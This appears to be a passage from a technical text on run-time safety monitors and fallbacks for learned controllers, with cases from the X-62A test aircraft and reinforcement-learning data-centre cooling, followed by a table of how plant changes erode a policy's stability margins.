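The newer design also has several fallbacks, and calculates a separate safe region for each narrow range of path curvature. The monitor uses only the regions for the curves ahead, so it interrupts the policy less often than it would with one region safe for every curve. Its check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst. The proof covers only the curvatures the designers chose in advance. On a shared plant, it would also have to cover the neighbouring controllers' possible settings.

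### Safeguards on the X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified to imitate other aircraft, which makes it useful for testing experimental controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out the safeguards for testing a neural controller on such an aircraft. A run-time monitor supervises the neural controller, and separate safety trips can switch off both the monitor and the controller and restore normal F-16 handling. A safety pilot can take over at any time, and engineers simulate every scenario before flying it. The X-15-3 had no such automatic trip to stop its adaptive controller's final oscillation.

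Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a monitor that blends in a backup manoeuvre instead of switching to it. The monitor predicts where the manoeuvre would take the aircraft from its current state, and blends in more of it as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position, and the monitor prevented every violation. The flights did not test a learned policy, because the pilot was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related safeguard with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

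Blending two commands avoids sudden jumps, but it is harder to prove safe because the commands can cancel each other out. Either kind of monitor is another automatic controller on the aircraft, so the margin tests have to include it.

### Learned cooling in service

From 2016, Google's data centres used a step between logging and control, in which a learned system recommended cooling settings and human operators carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which applied its settings directly every five minutes. Google initially kept it within a narrow operating range and planned to widen the range later. The local control system checked every action against its own limits. If the learned system broke a safety limit, control switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state, and operators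 could return to the conventional rules at any time.

The company reports that the energy saving grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, and its account doesn't describe any failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller record from two commercial sites. The policy and the existing rule-based controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects would not count in the other's results. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Control returned automatically to the rule-based controller if the policy broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount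 or failed to produce an action. The building's operator then had to flip a switch to re-enable the policy.

Several things went wrong:

- The network that predicted energy use ignored the policy's actions, because the rule-based controller had rarely varied its settings in the training data. Its average prediction error looked good anyway. The researchers found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the prediction with what engineers expected.
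- Operators had specified 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. Some conflicted, and at times no permitted action remained.
- Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped or gave physically impossible readings.

None of these faults is an instability, and the trials did not measure stability margins. Every five minutes, the policy chose how many pumps and cooling towers to run and set targets for faster conventional loops to track. Such a slow outer loop is probably easier to keep stable than a policy that drives motors directly.

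### When to repeat the margin tests

Luo and colleagues also found that the plant changed during the trials. Sensor readings shifted suddenly after recalibration, chillers became more efficient after cleaning, and engineers made several changes to the software that carried out the policy's commands. The researchers also retrained the policy's network every day, so a margin test on one day's policy would not have covered the next day's.

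Each such change can invalidate an earlier margin test. Suppose a policy passed its test on the delayed tank beside one neighbour, each with a gain of 1.

| Event | Example on the tank | Policy's new gain margin (was 2.14) | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's software update | its gain rises to 1.5 | 1.64 | gain and delay margins, with the neighbour on and off |
| New unit on the same system | a third pump with a gain of 1 | 1.14 | the margins of every controller, one at a time and together |
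| New operating point | the tank is 25% narrower at a higher level | 1.36 | margins at the new level and at levels in between |
| Slower network | the delay of both pumps rises to 0.6 seconds | 1.62 | the delay margin, including delays that vary |
| Sensor recalibration | readings change 10% more for the same change in level | 1.86 | the gain margin |

Each of the five events alone takes the policy's gain margin below 2, the usual requirement, although the tank stays stable and an operator might notice nothing. If two happen together, the margin can fall much further. With a third pump and the slower network, it is 0.62, so the tank is unstable.

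The policy should return to limited authority until the new tests are complete. Owners of neighbouring equipment don't always announce their updates, so an operator also needs a way to detect them. The operator can do this with little effort by tracking how quickly ordinary disturbances die away. On the tank, the neighbour's update nearly doubles the time a disturbance takes to halve.
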